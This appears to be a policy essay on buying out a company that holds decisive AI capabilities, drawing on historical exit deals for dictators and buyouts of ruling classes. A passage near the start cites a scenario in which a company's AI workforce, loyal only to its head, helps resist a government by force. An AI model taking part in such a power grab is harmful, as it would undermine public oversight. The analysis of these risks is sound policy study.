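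Personalist rule is only a proxy here for having no protection after leaving office. If personalist rulers have also committed worse crimes, they would fear trials even with a party behind them. In Tanaka's data, however, competitive elections made departures safer regardless of regime type. He gives the example of Kenneth Kaunda, who lost Zambia's 1991 election with no established system of succession and was neither exiled nor executed. Tanaka also expects the threat of prosecution to push some autocrats towards reform, since they can offer it in exchange for immunity. The two findings are compatible if elections make departure safer for personalist rulers but few dare to hold them when neighbouring countries are holding trials.

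The head of an AI company would differ greatly from a personalist ruler in one respect. If she built her system lawfully, there would be nothing to try her for, and she would retire as an ordinary rich person in a country with working courts. Personalist rulers have generally kept their own courts from working. A large company also has shareholders, lenders, lawyers and thousands of employees who will remain after she leaves. They can lobby and sue on her behalf, much as a party would for a former ruler, provided their interests align with hers.

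The head of an AI company resembles a dictator more closely as she nears a decisive capability. In Forethought's scenario, the company replaces its staff with AI and then resists the government by force. By then, she has dismissed the people who might have defended her afterwards and given prosecutors grounds to charge her. Her remaining protection is an AI workforce loyal only to her, which the buyer wants her to hand over. Just after the sale, she would be more exposed than almost any dictator in these studies, because even a personalist ruler still has relatives and military officers who might protect him.

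Other holders would be in a stronger position after giving up control, since military officers would still have an army around them and a president would still have a party. A buyer might therefore do better to approach a company while it still has a human staff, and to pay employees and shareholders under the same contract as its head. The buyer could then not cheat the head without also cheating thousands of people who vote and can afford lawyers, and none of them would need a veto over the AI system.

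## Bargains with individual rulers

Statistics on how rulers leave office show how often former rulers were punished, but seldom what they had been promised. Individual bargains make it easier to judge whether such promises hold. In each of these five, a ruler gave up office in return for some mixture of safety, money and continued influence.

| Ruler | Offer | Guarantor | What he kept | Result |
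|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raoul Cédras, Haiti, 1994 | Amnesty, exile, rent on three houses | United States and Panama | His fortune | The promise held |
| Augusto Pinochet, Chile, 1990 | No trial at home | Chile's constitution and army | Command of the army, then a Senate seat | Britain arrested him in 1998 |
| Charles Taylor, Liberia, 2003 | Asylum | Nigeria | A villa in exile | Nigeria gave him up in 2006 |
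| Ali Abdullah Saleh, Yemen, 2012 | Immunity | Yemen's parliament and the Gulf states | His party, loyal troops, his fortune | Saleh helped rebels take the capital |
| Yahya Jammeh, The Gambia, 2017 | Safety, lawful property, a right to return | Regional bodies and the UN | What he could take abroad | Safe in exile, but he lost property at home |

### Cheap promises to a Haitian general

In 1991 Haiti's army, under Lieutenant General Raoul Cédras, overthrew the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide. On 18 September 1994, with an American invasion about to begin, the former US president Jimmy Carter signed an agreement with Émile Jonassaint, whom the army had installed as president. The *Agreement Signed by Jimmy Carter and Emile Jonassaint* (1994), in the PA-X Peace Agreements Database, provides for "certain military officers" to accept "early and honorable retirement" once parliament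 passed a general amnesty or on 15 October, whichever came first. It does not name Cédras and has no clause on money, exile or enforcement, but American troops landed the next day and could enforce it.

The amnesty that Haiti's Senate passed on 8 October pardoned the military for political crimes but left open prosecutions for human rights abuses, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ex-Leader Cedras and Family Exiled to Panama* (1994). Cédras then put off leaving until the United States promised to rent his home, his mother-in-law's house and a beach house. Sources in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Gives Cedras a Lucrative Deal to Get Out of Haiti* (1994) put the rent on his home at $4,000 a month, a year in advance. Other sources expected the whole package, including flights and a year's living costs for his relatives and associates, to cost millions of dollars. American officials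 said they were paying market rents and denied paying bribes. They also announced the release of the military leaders' frozen assets, which they said they had always intended to allow when Aristide returned.

The $48,000 rent for Cédras's home can hardly have been decisive, since a banking source told the newspaper that he had tens of millions. Earlier in the year he had turned down a package worth millions because he was sure that the Americans were bluffing. By October their soldiers were in his capital, and it was this threat that persuaded him to leave, while the money settled only the details of his departure.

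This bargain held. Panama gave Cédras asylum, though Deseret News (1994) reported that it provided guards for only two weeks. Five years later, Human Rights Watch (1999) complained that Panama had taken no legal action against him, although it had ratified the UN convention against torture. A Haitian court convicted him in absentia in 2000 over a massacre in the Raboteau district, but he stayed in Panama. The promise was easy to keep because the Americans had paid the rent in advance, Panama had only to do nothing, and Cédras had no army with which to return. A buyer of AI capabilities would find it much harder to leave a former holder alone if she might still have a copy of her system.

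### Guarantees that other people undid

Augusto Pinochet had stronger protection, most of which he had designed himself. After losing a referendum in 1988, he handed over Chile's presidency in March 1990 under a constitution that his government had written. An amnesty from 1978 covered most crimes of his first years in power. He also kept command of the army until 1998, when he took a seat in the Senate for life. His command of the army was useful to him in May 1993, when soldiers in combat dress gathered in the centre of Santiago while investigators were looking into army payments to his son. The civilian government later let the inquiry drop.

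In October 1998 British police arrested Pinochet in a London clinic at the request of a Spanish judge. Chile's government kept to the bargain and asked for his return, although its foreign minister had spent years in exile under him. Spain and Britain, which breached the bargain, had never agreed to it. Britain sent him home after sixteen months on grounds of ill health, but by then Chilean judges were finding ways around the amnesty. They treated disappearances as ongoing kidnappings, which put them outside the amnesty's 1978 cut-off date. He died in 2006 facing charges in several cases, without having been convicted. A company head would gain little from immunity in one country if she could never safely leave it.

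Charles Taylor of Liberia depended on a foreign host when he gave up power. A UN-backed court in neighbouring Sierra Leone unsealed an indictment against him in June 2003, while he was at a peace conference in Ghana. As rebels advanced on the capital, he stepped down on 11 August and moved to Calabar, Nigeria (Residual Special Court for Sierra Leone, *Charles Taylor*). Human Rights Watch (2006) described his asylum as a temporary measure to end the bloodshed and said the United States and the African Union supported it.

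Charles Taylor's exile in Nigeria lasted two and a half years. Liberia's newly elected president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, asked Nigeria to hand him over on 5 March 2006. On 25 March President Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria, who was due in Washington that week, told her that Liberia could take him into custody. Taylor disappeared from his villa within 48 hours, and the Nigerian authorities caught him on 29 March as he tried to cross into Cameroon, according to International Justice Monitor. The Special Court for Sierra Leone later sentenced him to fifty years in prison.

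It is debatable whether Nigeria broke its word. In JURIST's *Charles Taylor transfer statement [Nigeria Government]* (2006), the Nigerian government says it had resisted pressure to "violate the understanding of 2003" and had always maintained that it would hand Taylor over only to an elected Liberian government that asked for him. Nigeria had also warned him, soon after he arrived, to stop meddling in Liberian politics. But if the understanding did include that exception, Taylor had traded the presidency for safety until roughly Liberia's next election. Like the departed ruler in Acemoglu's model, he had no way to punish anyone for ending the arrangement.

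Sirleaf was also among the negotiators when Yahya Jammeh refused to accept his defeat in the Gambian election of December 2016. West African troops had already entered the country when he left for Equatorial Guinea on 21 January 2017. ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, then issued a *Joint Declaration* with the African Union and the United Nations. According to Gulf Times, under the declaration he could return whenever he liked, "no legislative measures" would infringe his rights or safety, and nobody would seize property "lawfully" belonging to him.

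Bloomberg's *West Africa to Ensure Jammeh Keeps Assets, Won't Be Sanctioned* reported that this meant he would not face prosecution either. Senegal's foreign minister, Mankeur Ndiaye, denied it. He said that Jammeh's team had "concocted" a declaration giving Jammeh "essentially impunity" (Africanews, 2017) and, in CNBC Africa's fuller account, that nobody had signed it. The three organisations published their text only after Jammeh had left, so he could no longer hold out for better wording.

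A Gambian commission of inquiry later reported that Yahya Jammeh had taken at least $362 million, the government sold some of his property, and a truth commission recommended putting him on trial. The Point, a Gambian newspaper, argues that nobody ever signed a concrete agreement on his return. On a strict reading, the seizures broke no promise, because the promise covered only property he "lawfully" owned, and the government could still take whatever it could show he had stolen. He has avoided trial mainly because his host country has let him stay. A well-advised holder of decisive AI capabilities would want a signed agreement before giving up control, and an independent court to decide which property was lawfully theirs.

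### A ruler who used what he kept

In Yemen, the ruler broke the bargain. In November 2011, after months of protests, Ali Abdullah Saleh agreed to step down under a plan from the neighbouring Gulf monarchies. In January 2012 parliament passed a law giving him complete immunity from prosecution and narrower protection to officials who had served under him. His deputy, Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi, replaced him as president in February. Saleh did not have to leave the country or politics. He continued to lead his party, which held half the posts in the transitional cabinet, and his son remained commander of the Republican Guard for a time.

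Nobody prosecuted Saleh. But in 2014 troops loyal to him helped the Houthis, rebels he had fought for years as president, take the capital. Hadi's government fell within months, and a long war began. Saleh turned on the Houthis in December 2017, and they killed him within days.

Pinochet and Saleh both kept soldiers after leaving office. Pinochet used his troops to defend the terms of his departure, but Saleh used his to regain power. One reason may be that Chile's army was an institution with its own stake in the constitution, whereas Saleh's best units answered to his family. Yemen's immunity law was also unconditional, so Saleh kept his protection whatever he did next. A buyer who lets a holder keep some power could at least make her immunity and money conditional on her not trying to rebuild what she sold.

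In 2015 a UN panel of experts reported estimates of Saleh's fortune ranging from $32 billion to $60 billion. The higher figures look implausible for a country whose economy produced roughly $35 billion a year. But if he had even half of the lower figure, he already had a sizeable part of the $50 billion that the public body offers the company head. The money did not satisfy him, and it probably helped pay for his return.

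### Offers that rulers turned down

In 2003 Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in return for better relations with the West. When Libyans rebelled in 2011, NATO countries bombed his forces. That June the Turkish prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, said Turkey had offered Gaddafi a guarantee and help leaving for wherever he chose, but had received no reply. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Gaddafi's arrest the same month, and rebels killed him in October. Krcmaric sees him as one of the rulers who stay in their own countries because they fear foreign courts. But Gaddafi had also already surrendered one source of power, and some of the countries that had welcomed this were now attacking him.

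After Laurent Gbagbo of Côte d'Ivoire, a former history professor, refused to concede the 2010 election, President Obama reportedly telephoned to offer him asylum and a visiting post at Boston University, according to *It's distasteful*, an extract from Klaas's book on Western dealings with despots. Gbagbo stayed to fight, and about 3,000 people died in the conflict. He spent more than seven years in custody before International Criminal Court judges acquitted him in 2019.

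Much more is on record about the offers to Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, though a lot of it comes from anonymous sources. On 21 November 2025, during an American military build-up in the Caribbean, he spoke to President Trump by phone. Three sources in Baird Maritime's *Trump rejected Maduro requests on call* said he was willing to leave if he and his family received full legal amnesty, including the removal of all US sanctions and an end to the case at the International Criminal Court. He also asked for sanctions relief for more than 100 officials. Latin Times, citing the Miami Herald, reported that he offered free elections if he could keep control of the armed forces, while Washington wanted him to resign at once.

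Trump could not have granted all of this, because the United States does not belong to the court and has no authority to close its cases. Leaving Maduro in control of the army would also have let him keep most of the power he was supposedly giving up.

Russia proposed asylum and personal security for Maduro through the Vatican, according to diplomatic sources cited in bne IntelliNews' *Russia offered Maduro asylum via Vatican before US capture, sources say* (2026). In late December he rejected an American offer of exile in Turkey, according to Latin Times (2026), citing the New York Times. American forces seized him on 3 January 2026. Two days later he pleaded not guilty in a New York court, while his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, insisted that Venezuela's government was still in control, according to DW (2026).

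Maduro seems to have believed the November call had gone well, according to NDTV's *Nicolas Maduro Rejected Asylum Offers While US Planned His Capture*. Cédras had made a similar mistake early in 1994, but he got a second chance to settle when the invasion was imminent. Both men underestimated the chance of force and so asked too much for leaving. The holder of an untested AI system could misjudge her position in the same way, and so could the governments facing her.

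### Rulers who fled without a deal

Krcmaric's *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) listed Bashar al-Assad of Syria among the rulers who preferred clinging to power to going abroad. In December 2024, with his army collapsing, Assad fled to Moscow, where Russia gave him asylum. Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister of Bangladesh, had flown to India that August as crowds marched on her residence. In November 2025 a tribunal in Dhaka sentenced her to death in absentia for crimes against humanity, and at the end of that year India was still sheltering her.

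Neither exchanged power for safety, because both had already lost power by the time they left. Their escapes are compatible with Krcmaric's finding that exile has become rarer for rulers responsible for mass killing, and both went to large states outside the International Criminal Court. Such refuges can make an early bargain harder to reach, because a ruler who expects to be able to escape at the last moment has less reason to give up power while he might still win.

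### A standing offer of five million dollars

Rulers received all of these offers in a crisis. Mo Ibrahim, a British-Sudanese telecoms billionaire, has also made a standing offer to African leaders since 2007. His prize pays $5 million over ten years and then $200,000 a year for life. Winners may apply for another $200,000 a year for their own philanthropy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. To be eligible, a head of state or government must have won office democratically, served their constitutional term and left within the previous three calendar years, according to the Mo Ibrahim Foundation. An independent committee then decides whether any eligible leader was exceptional enough to win.

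The prize committee usually chooses no winner, as it did in twelve of the eighteen years from 2007 to 2024. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation (2025) announced the most recent of these decisions without giving reasons. The winners are Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique (2007), Festus Mogae of Botswana (2008), Pedro Pires of Cape Verde (2011), Hifikepunye Pohamba of Namibia (2014), Sirleaf of Liberia (2017) and Mahamadou Issoufou of Niger (2020). Nelson Mandela also received an honorary award. Sirleaf now chairs the committee.

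At a discount rate of 5%, the payments are worth about $5.1 million to a winner who lives for another 25 years. For a leader still in office, that value must be multiplied by the chance of winning. In *The Ibrahim Prize for Excellence among African Leaders* (2013), the economist Frankel notes that as few as three people may be eligible in a typical year. Each stays eligible for three years, so there would be about one new candidate a year. With six winners in eighteen years, each candidate would have roughly a one-in-three chance, and the offer would be worth about $1.7 million to a leader who was already sure of leaving on time, or less if more people are eligible.

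This is very little compared with what a corrupt ruler can take. By the commission's figure, Jammeh took about $16 million a year, so the full prize is less than he took in four months. Africa Is Country's *Mo Ibrahim does not have all the answers* (2021) makes the same complaint and adds that office brings other rewards that money can't compensate for.

Frankel agrees that the prize is unlikely to sway a ruler already corrupted by power. He thinks five million dollars should matter to a decent leader in a last lawful term, who faces a retirement with little money or prestige and perhaps persecution by a successor. He suspects that it doesn't because nobody can count on getting it. He wonders whether the committee ever tells leaders in their final term that they are good candidates, and suggests keeping former leaders eligible for five or ten years.

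No study appears to have found that the prize changed a leader's behaviour. Africa Is a Country points out that the number of African countries rated "Not Free" by Freedom House, an American research group, rose from 14 in 2006 to 20 in 2021, but so much else affected those countries that this is poor evidence against the prize. Africanews (2021) observed that Issoufou left after two terms, while Alpha Condé of Guinea and Alassane Ouattara of Côte d'Ivoire pushed through constitutional changes to run for third terms. All three had the same offer, and nobody knows whether Issoufou would have stayed without it, so the winners are poor evidence that the prize works. A better test would compare leaders who reached their term limits before and after 2007, in Africa and elsewhere, but there have been so few such leaders that it could detect only a large effect.

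The prize's one clear merit as a model for a buyout is that the money comes from a private foundation, so a vengeful successor can't stop the payments. Its weakness is that the committee judges leaders only after they have left office. A standing offer to AI companies would need conditions that a holder could check for herself before giving anything up.

### The case for letting wrongdoers go

Many people find exit deals repugnant because they let wrongdoers keep stolen money and avoid trial. A dictator's fortune often belongs to the people he robbed, and his victims have a claim to see him in court. When Cédras left, an economist in Haiti told the Los Angeles Times, "I think it is a bad deal," because Cédras had enriched himself and made poor people more miserable.

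Klaas replies that punishing a leader is sometimes the worse of two evils. He compares lenient treatment to shooting down a civilian airliner that is about to crash into a stadium of 50,000 people. The comparison makes the case for a deal look stronger than it is, because anyone watching the airliner knows what will happen if they do nothing. The number of lives a deal saves depends on what the ruler would otherwise have done, which is harder to know. If Gbagbo had gone to Boston before the fighting spread, most of the 3,000 who died might have lived. Cédras could not have resisted an American invasion for long, so the deal with him probably saved fewer lives.

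Some deals also concede more than they need to. In *Golden Handcuffs* (The Globalist, 2017), Klaas argues that the United States should have guaranteed Cédras's safety but made him forfeit assets and accept a long period of house arrest. He would reserve payoffs for rulers who were merely corrupt and prosecute the very worst at the International Criminal Court. He also thinks despots should be left unsure which treatment they will get, so that they still fear the consequences of their crimes. That fear may deter them beforehand, but the uncertainty has to end once negotiations begin, because a ruler who thinks he may be sent to The Hague will not leave.

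In *Getting away with it?*, Nili (2023) argues that a society emerging from autocracy is normally entitled to accept exile for its ruler, even though this weakens the deterrence of autocrats elsewhere. He argues that foreign countries entangled in the ruler's regime then normally have a decisive duty to help the ruler leave, unless there is clear evidence that most people in that society object. Nili considers such entanglement inevitable with rulers who steal, particularly for rich Western democracies. He extends the argument to murderous rulers because he thinks that what an entangled country owes the ruler's victims outweighs its general reasons to support international justice.

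This answers the objection that foreigners have no right to waive justice on behalf of others, but it relies heavily on knowing what the society wants. In Haiti, Carter signed his agreement with a president whom the army had appointed, and parliament debated the amnesty with foreign troops in the country. A majority may also want peace on terms that a persecuted minority would reject. And if a society may accept a deal, its first elected government may feel entitled to withdraw from it, as Sirleaf's in effect did in Liberia. Allowing withdrawal makes every such promise unreliable, but forbidding it binds voters to whatever their predecessors conceded under duress.

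Most of the objection does not apply to a holder who has committed no crime. She has no stolen fortune to return and no victims waiting for a trial, so the payment would not let her escape a punishment she deserves, though people could still call it unfair. Nili's argument for helping her to leave is also much weaker, because it depends on what other countries owe to a ruler's victims.

Guarantees are also easier to give to an innocent holder. A promise like the one made to Jammeh, which protected only property that "lawfully" belonged to him, gives an honest person nearly everything she needs but is of little use to a thief. A buyer could offer a holder protection for her lawful property and immunity for acts she had disclosed, and refuse anything wider. If she insisted on blanket immunity like Saleh's, the buyer would have a reason to look more closely at what she had done. Her insistence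 would not prove guilt, since an innocent person can reasonably fear a hostile prosecutor or a later change in the law.

Some holders would fall in between, such as one who had hurt nobody but had hidden her system's abilities from regulators or bought computers in breach of export rules. Governments often settle such offences for a fine, so leniency would not have to be justified by saving lives. If she had used the system to kill people or depose a government, the objection to leniency would apply in full, and the only good reply would be that refusing her terms would lead to more deaths.

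## Ruling classes that were paid to give up governing rights

Governments have sometimes bought out a whole ruling class at once. The four cases here are Scottish lords with private courts, Irish landowners who chose members of parliament, Japan's domain lords and samurai, and the princes of India. They owned governing rights much as they owned land, and expected to leave them to their children. Britain paid the Scottish and Irish owners in full. Japan replaced its yearly payments with bonds that lost much of their value, and India stopped paying after 22 years.

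### Scottish courts

In the 1740s many Scottish landowners could try and punish the people who lived around them. Some held a *regality*, a district where the lord's court handled most of the cases that the king's courts handled elsewhere. Others had inherited the post of sheriff, the chief judge of a county. Of Scotland's 33 sheriffs in 1745, the Crown had appointed eight, three held the post for life, and the other 22 had inherited it. They usually hired lawyers to judge cases for them, and these lawyers lived on a percentage of the fines.

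In 1745 the Jacobites rose to restore the exiled Stuart kings, and after the army defeated them, ministers decided that hereditary courts were dangerous in private hands. Lord Hardwicke, the Lord Chancellor, argued that people will follow whoever has the power to protect or hurt them. But the union of England and Scotland in 1707 had recognised the jurisdictions as property, so the *Heritable Jurisdictions (Scotland) Act 1746* promised "satisfaction to the proprietors", though Jacobites got nothing. The Lords passed the bill on 2 June 1747 and received a bill from the Commons to confiscate traitors' estates the same day, according to British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 27*. Loyal lords who disliked the price could see that they might have lost their courts without payment.

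A pamphlet of the time, *Observations upon a bill*, opposed the purchase, arguing that nobody could assess or accept a sum of money for the jurisdictions. The Duke of Argyll, who stood to receive one of the largest payments, cited Montesquieu's view that private courts were a check on the Crown. Hardwicke answered that an absolute monarchy might need such a check, but that Britain's constitution already limited its king. A public body buying out an AI company would need an equally good answer, because the company may be the last check on the governments behind that body.

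The judges of the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, examined each owner's title and valued it. The owners received about £152,000 altogether, having asked for several times as much. In *Cavers Douglas's Case* the court accepted a hereditary sheriff's claim but capped it at L.20,000 (presumably Scots pounds, or about £1,667 sterling) because of a private act of 1633. In *The Earl of Morton v The King's Advocate* the judges refused to pay the earl separately for his criminal jurisdiction in Orkney, since he already had a claim for the sheriffship there. In *Major Dalrymple v The King's Advocate* they awarded nothing for a minor hereditary post on the lands of a former monastery.

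The owners also gave up their courts before they were paid. The jurisdictions ended on 25 March 1748. On 19 April George II sent the House of Lords a message, which British History Online reproduces, saying that all of them were "actually extinguished" and asking for help in compensating the owners. Acemoglu's model implies that Parliament would then keep the money. Parliament paid, perhaps because the sum was small and due only once, and because Scottish lords and their relatives sat in Parliament.

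Section 2 of the Heritable Jurisdictions Act let the sellers keep the lands, rents and duties that went with their offices, and section 24 let the owner of a regality or other abolished jurisdiction go on holding a lower court for his barony. Parliament did not repeal either section until 1993. Section 25 stopped the Crown from creating new jurisdictions for anything beyond collecting rents and similar dues. The lords were still landlords after losing the abolished jurisdictions, so tenants who had once feared them as judges could still fear eviction.

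### Irish parliamentary seats

Until 1800 Ireland had its own parliament, with 300 members in its House of Commons. Most sat for boroughs, and in many boroughs a single landowner, the *patron*, decided who won. A patron could give his two seats to relatives, sell them at each election, or sell the whole borough to another landowner.

The British government wanted to merge this parliament with its own, particularly after the Irish rebellion of 1798 raised fears of a French invasion through Ireland. It had plenty of troops in Ireland but chose to seek a vote of the Irish parliament, and in January 1799 the Irish Commons were too hostile for the plan to go ahead. Ministers then offered the patrons compensation. On 6 February 1800 the House voted for union by 158 to 115, according to The Irish Times' *A history of Ireland in 100 objects*. Ireland had 100 members in the new joint parliament, only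 35 of them for boroughs, according to Virtual St Stephen's, a site on the history of Parliament.

The price was a flat £15,000 for each borough that lost both its members, or £7,500 per seat. Library Ireland's *The Union (1799-1800)* gives £15,000 as the price of a single seat, but its total of £1,260,000 equals £15,000 for each of the 84 such boroughs. Ulster Historical Foundation's *40 Geo. III, c. 34*, which summarizes the compensation act, confirms the rate per borough. It also describes five commissioners to handle the claims, and salaries for life for people whose offices were abolished.

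Patrons had long traded boroughs among themselves, so the government had a market price for a share in governing. The £15,000 was roughly what a borough had been selling for. The buyer of an AI capability would have no such market price to refer to.

Historians disagree about whether the Irish Parliament was bribed into union with Britain. The Irish Times calls it wholesale bribery and reports that the government spent £32,336 of secret service money on votes, when the law allowed it £5,000 for domestic purposes. History Ireland's *"An Act of Power & Corruption"?* reports that G. C. Bolton returned to the primary sources in 1966 and concluded that bribery played at most a very minor part, and that borough compensation, patronage and the Catholic question mattered far more. The compensation did not depend on how a patron voted, and the largest payment, about £52,000, went to the Marquess of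 Downshire, who had opposed the union. But it would be paid only if the union passed, which gave every patron a reason to want it. Library Ireland adds that the government dismissed office-holders who came out against the union.

The Irish parliament passed the compensation act itself, so the sellers set the terms of their own payment while they could still refuse to sell. The new parliament honoured those terms and was still receiving the commissioners' proceedings in 1805. The cost was added to Ireland's national debt, so Irish taxpayers paid the patrons for the seats, though most had never had a real say in who held them.

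The patrons' families remained in politics. Many owned land in the counties, which now had most of Ireland's seats. Irish peers chose 28 peers from among themselves to sit in the House of Lords, and the *Union with Ireland Act 1800* allowed others to stand for the House of Commons.

English patrons did much worse in 1832, when the Reform Act abolished 56 small boroughs without paying their owners anything. William Pitt had proposed buying out some English boroughs in 1785, but Parliament refused. By 1832 there was enormous public pressure for reform, and the king had agreed to create enough new peers to get the bill through the Lords. The patrons therefore no longer had the power to block abolition, which the Irish owners still had when they sold.

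### Japan's lords and samurai

In 1868 a group of samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, overthrew the shogun in the name of the emperor. About 270 lords still ruled domains with their own taxes and armies, and they paid their samurai hereditary stipends, mostly in rice. In 1869 the lords formally returned their lands to the emperor, who appointed them governors of the same lands. Two years later the new government brought several thousand troops to Tokyo, abolished the domains and dismissed the governors.

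The lords did well out of giving up their domains. They kept an income equal to a tenth of the domains' revenue and joined a new peerage, and the government took over the domains' debts. It also took over the samurai's stipends, which consumed as much as half of all state revenue, according to Samurai Archives, a reference site on Japanese history. The government was paying several hundred thousand warriors while building a conscript army that made them unnecessary.

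In December 1873, Japan's government offered a grant to samurai with stipends of less than 100 koku of rice (18,000 litres) who would voluntarily give them up. It paid half in cash and half in government certificates, according to the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend (25Yen)*. In 1874 it extended the offer to larger stipends, and in 1876 it made the exchange compulsory for everyone with a stipend and paid in bonds.

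*Samurai disestablished* sets out the terms, which were harshest for the rich. Anyone with a stipend of ¥1,000 a year or more got bonds worth five to seven and a half years' income, at 5% interest. People with smaller stipends got bonds worth up to fourteen years' income, at up to 7%. The table shows how these terms changed the yearly income of two samurai and a lord. It uses the most generous terms for the smallest stipend and both ends of the range for the largest.

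| Stipend | Years' income | Bond | Interest rate | Interest a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¥20 | 14 | ¥280 | 7% | ¥19.60 |
| ¥1,000 | 7.5 | ¥7,500 | 5% | ¥375 |
| ¥10,000 | 5 | ¥50,000 | 5% | ¥2,500 |

The lord was still rich after losing three-quarters of his income, while the poorest samurai kept 98% of an income that had never been enough to live on. The government issued about ¥174 million in bonds. Some 500 of the largest recipients got an average of about ¥60,000 each. More than a quarter of a million ordinary samurai got an average of about ¥415 in bonds, which paid ¥29 a year, less than an unskilled labourer earned.

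Samurai revolted in Saga in 1874 and in three places in the autumn of 1876. In early 1877 Saigō Takamori, a hero of the 1868 revolution that had brought the government to power, led tens of thousands of men from Satsuma, in the far south-west, against it. The government's conscripts did not defeat him until September. Samurai Archives reports that many scholars see the loss of stipends and other privileges as the main cause of the revolts. The timing of the 1876 and 1877 revolts is consistent with this, but the Saga revolt came before the exchange of stipends became compulsory, and in 1876 the government had also banned samurai from wearing their swords in public. More compensation might have stopped some samurai from rebelling, but it would have done little for those who objected to losing their place as warriors.

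The revolts also reduced the value of the bonds. To pay for the war of 1877, the government printed money and borrowed ¥15 million from the Fifteenth National Bank, which former lords had founded with their bonds as capital. Other new banks issued their own notes, backed by the bonds. The price of rice roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880. Stipends paid in rice would have kept their value, but the government had converted them to money in 1875, so the interest on a samurai's bond now bought about half as much rice. Prices fell after 1881, but by then many samurai had sold their bonds or lost them in failed businesses.

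The government kept paying interest on the bonds and redeemed them over the following decades. Former lords sat in the upper house of the parliament that opened in 1890. Ordinary samurai had no reserved seats there, although many of the new state's officials, officers and teachers came from samurai families.

### The Indian princes

When the British left India in 1947, more than 560 princes lost British protection. Their states covered nearly half of India's area and held more than a quarter of its people. India's negotiators, Vallabhbhai Patel and V. P. Menon, at first asked them to hand over only defence, foreign affairs and communications, and most agreed. Over the next two years the government persuaded them to merge their states into India completely. Hyderabad, the richest state, refused to join India, and the Indian army invaded it in September 1948.

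In return each ruler got a *privy purse*, a yearly payment to him and his successors. A common formula gave him 15% of the first 100,000 rupees of his state's annual revenue, 10% of the next 400,000, and 7.5% of anything above that. A state with a revenue of a million rupees therefore earned its ruler

15,000 + 40,000 + 37,500 = 92,500 rupees a year.

Payments were usually capped at a million rupees (ten lakh), which this formula reached at a revenue of about 13 million. Geographic Insights, a website hosted by Harvard, lists six exceptions to this "ten lakh rule", including Hyderabad and Mysore. Some princes also served as Rajpramukhs, the ceremonial heads of the new Indian states, until India abolished the post in 1956.

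The guarantee looked strong, except that article 363 of the constitution barred the courts from hearing disputes over the agreements behind it. *Privy purse sums of Rulers* reproduces article 291, which charged the purses to the Consolidated Fund of India, so that parliament didn't have to vote the money each year, and exempted them from income tax. Article 362 protected the rulers' personal privileges.

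By 1970 the purses cost roughly 50 million rupees a year, well under 1% of central government revenue. Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, argued that abolishing them would promote equality and reduce the deficit, though the saving was too small to have been an important reason. In September the lower house approved the constitutional amendment needed to abolish them. In the upper house 149 members voted for it and 75 against, one vote short of the required two-thirds. The next day the president withdrew recognition from every ruler, which stopped the payments. Several princes sued, and in December the Supreme Court ruled in their favour.

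The victory lasted a year. Some former rulers stood for parliament in 1971 partly to save the purses. The cricketer Mansoor Ali Khan Pataudi got barely 5% of the vote, but Vijaya Raje Scindia and her son both won seats. Gandhi won the election by a landslide, and *The Constitution (Twenty-Sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (1971) removed articles 291 and 362 and ended the state's obligations.

Some families sued again, and the Supreme Court of India decided their case more than twenty years later, in *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao etc. etc. v. Union of India* (1993). The families argued that the rulers had received the purses in exchange for their sovereignty, and that abolishing them broke the bargain on which India's unity rested. The government replied that the agreements were not contracts, because contracts are enforceable in court and article 363 made these agreements unenforceable. It was relying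 on a clause that the state itself had written to keep the agreements out of court.

The judges upheld the amendment. They held that "a moral obligation cannot be converted into a legal obligation" and that they could not judge an amendment's wisdom so long as it left the constitution's basic structure intact. Justice Mohan, concurring, accepted that repudiating the guarantees might undo "a just quid pro quo", but thought the government could always revoke such a guarantee in the public interest. He also doubted that the purses had bought India's unity. In his view, the princely states merged because their people wanted to be equal citizens of an independent country. If he was right, the princes were about to lose their governing rights anyway, as the English patrons did in 1832, but the princes received payments for 22 years.

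India's former princes kept their private property, and some of their families are still prominent in Indian politics. A son of the last ruling Maharaja of Patiala became chief minister of Punjab. The families' political influence came from voters, not from the agreements of the 1940s.

### One payment or many

| | What they sold | How the buyer set the price | Form | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
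| Scotland, 1748 | Private courts and hereditary offices | Judges valued each one | One payment, £152,000 in all | Paid; the lords kept their land |
| Ireland, 1800 | Control of 84 boroughs | Flat rate near the market price | One payment each, £1.26 million in all | Paid; the families stayed in politics |
| Japan, 1871–76 | Rule over domains, hereditary military service | A tenth of revenue for lords; later a scale by size of stipend | Income, then bonds | Stipends cancelled; bonds honoured, but inflation cut their value |
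| India, 1947–49 | Rule over more than 560 states | Share of revenue, usually capped | Yearly payments without end | Stopped in 1971 |

The simplest explanation for this pattern is that the buyers who kept their promises paid only once. Each further payment gives the buyer another chance to change its mind, and by then the people in charge may have had no part in the original deal. India stopped paying its princes' purses less than a decade after the men who negotiated them had died.

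The cost to the sellers can be put in numbers. At an interest rate of 5%, a purse of one million rupees a year, payable forever, is worth 20 million. The princes got about 22 years of it, which was worth 13.2 million at the start, without counting inflation or the reductions that the government often made when an heir succeeded. A prince who had foreseen this should have taken any lump sum above 13.2 million. More generally, if the buyer stops paying for good with probability *h* in any year, and the interest rate is *r*, a yearly payment *S* is worth

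S × (1 − h)/(r + h).

With both at 5%, this comes to 9.5 years' payments instead of 20. A buyer that the seller doesn't fully trust can therefore offer half as much money up front and leave her no worse off. But raising that money is difficult. Ireland had to borrow, and Japan, which had far less than ¥174 million available, paid in bonds.

Japan is the most useful case because the same government dealt with the same people twice. It cancelled the stipends within five years of taking them over, but for decades it honoured the bonds that replaced them. A stipend belonged to one samurai and his heirs, so ending it hurt only them. Banks held the bonds as capital, and owners could sell them to merchants, so a default would have ruined people whose money the government still wanted to borrow. This suggests paying a holder of AI capabilities in ordinary government debt or other widely owned assets,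 because a buyer can't easily cheat her without cheating all the other owners. Inflation could still erode the value of her bonds, so she would want bonds that rise with prices, or shares and land. The buyer could also still single her out with a special tax.

### Did strength or influence matter more?

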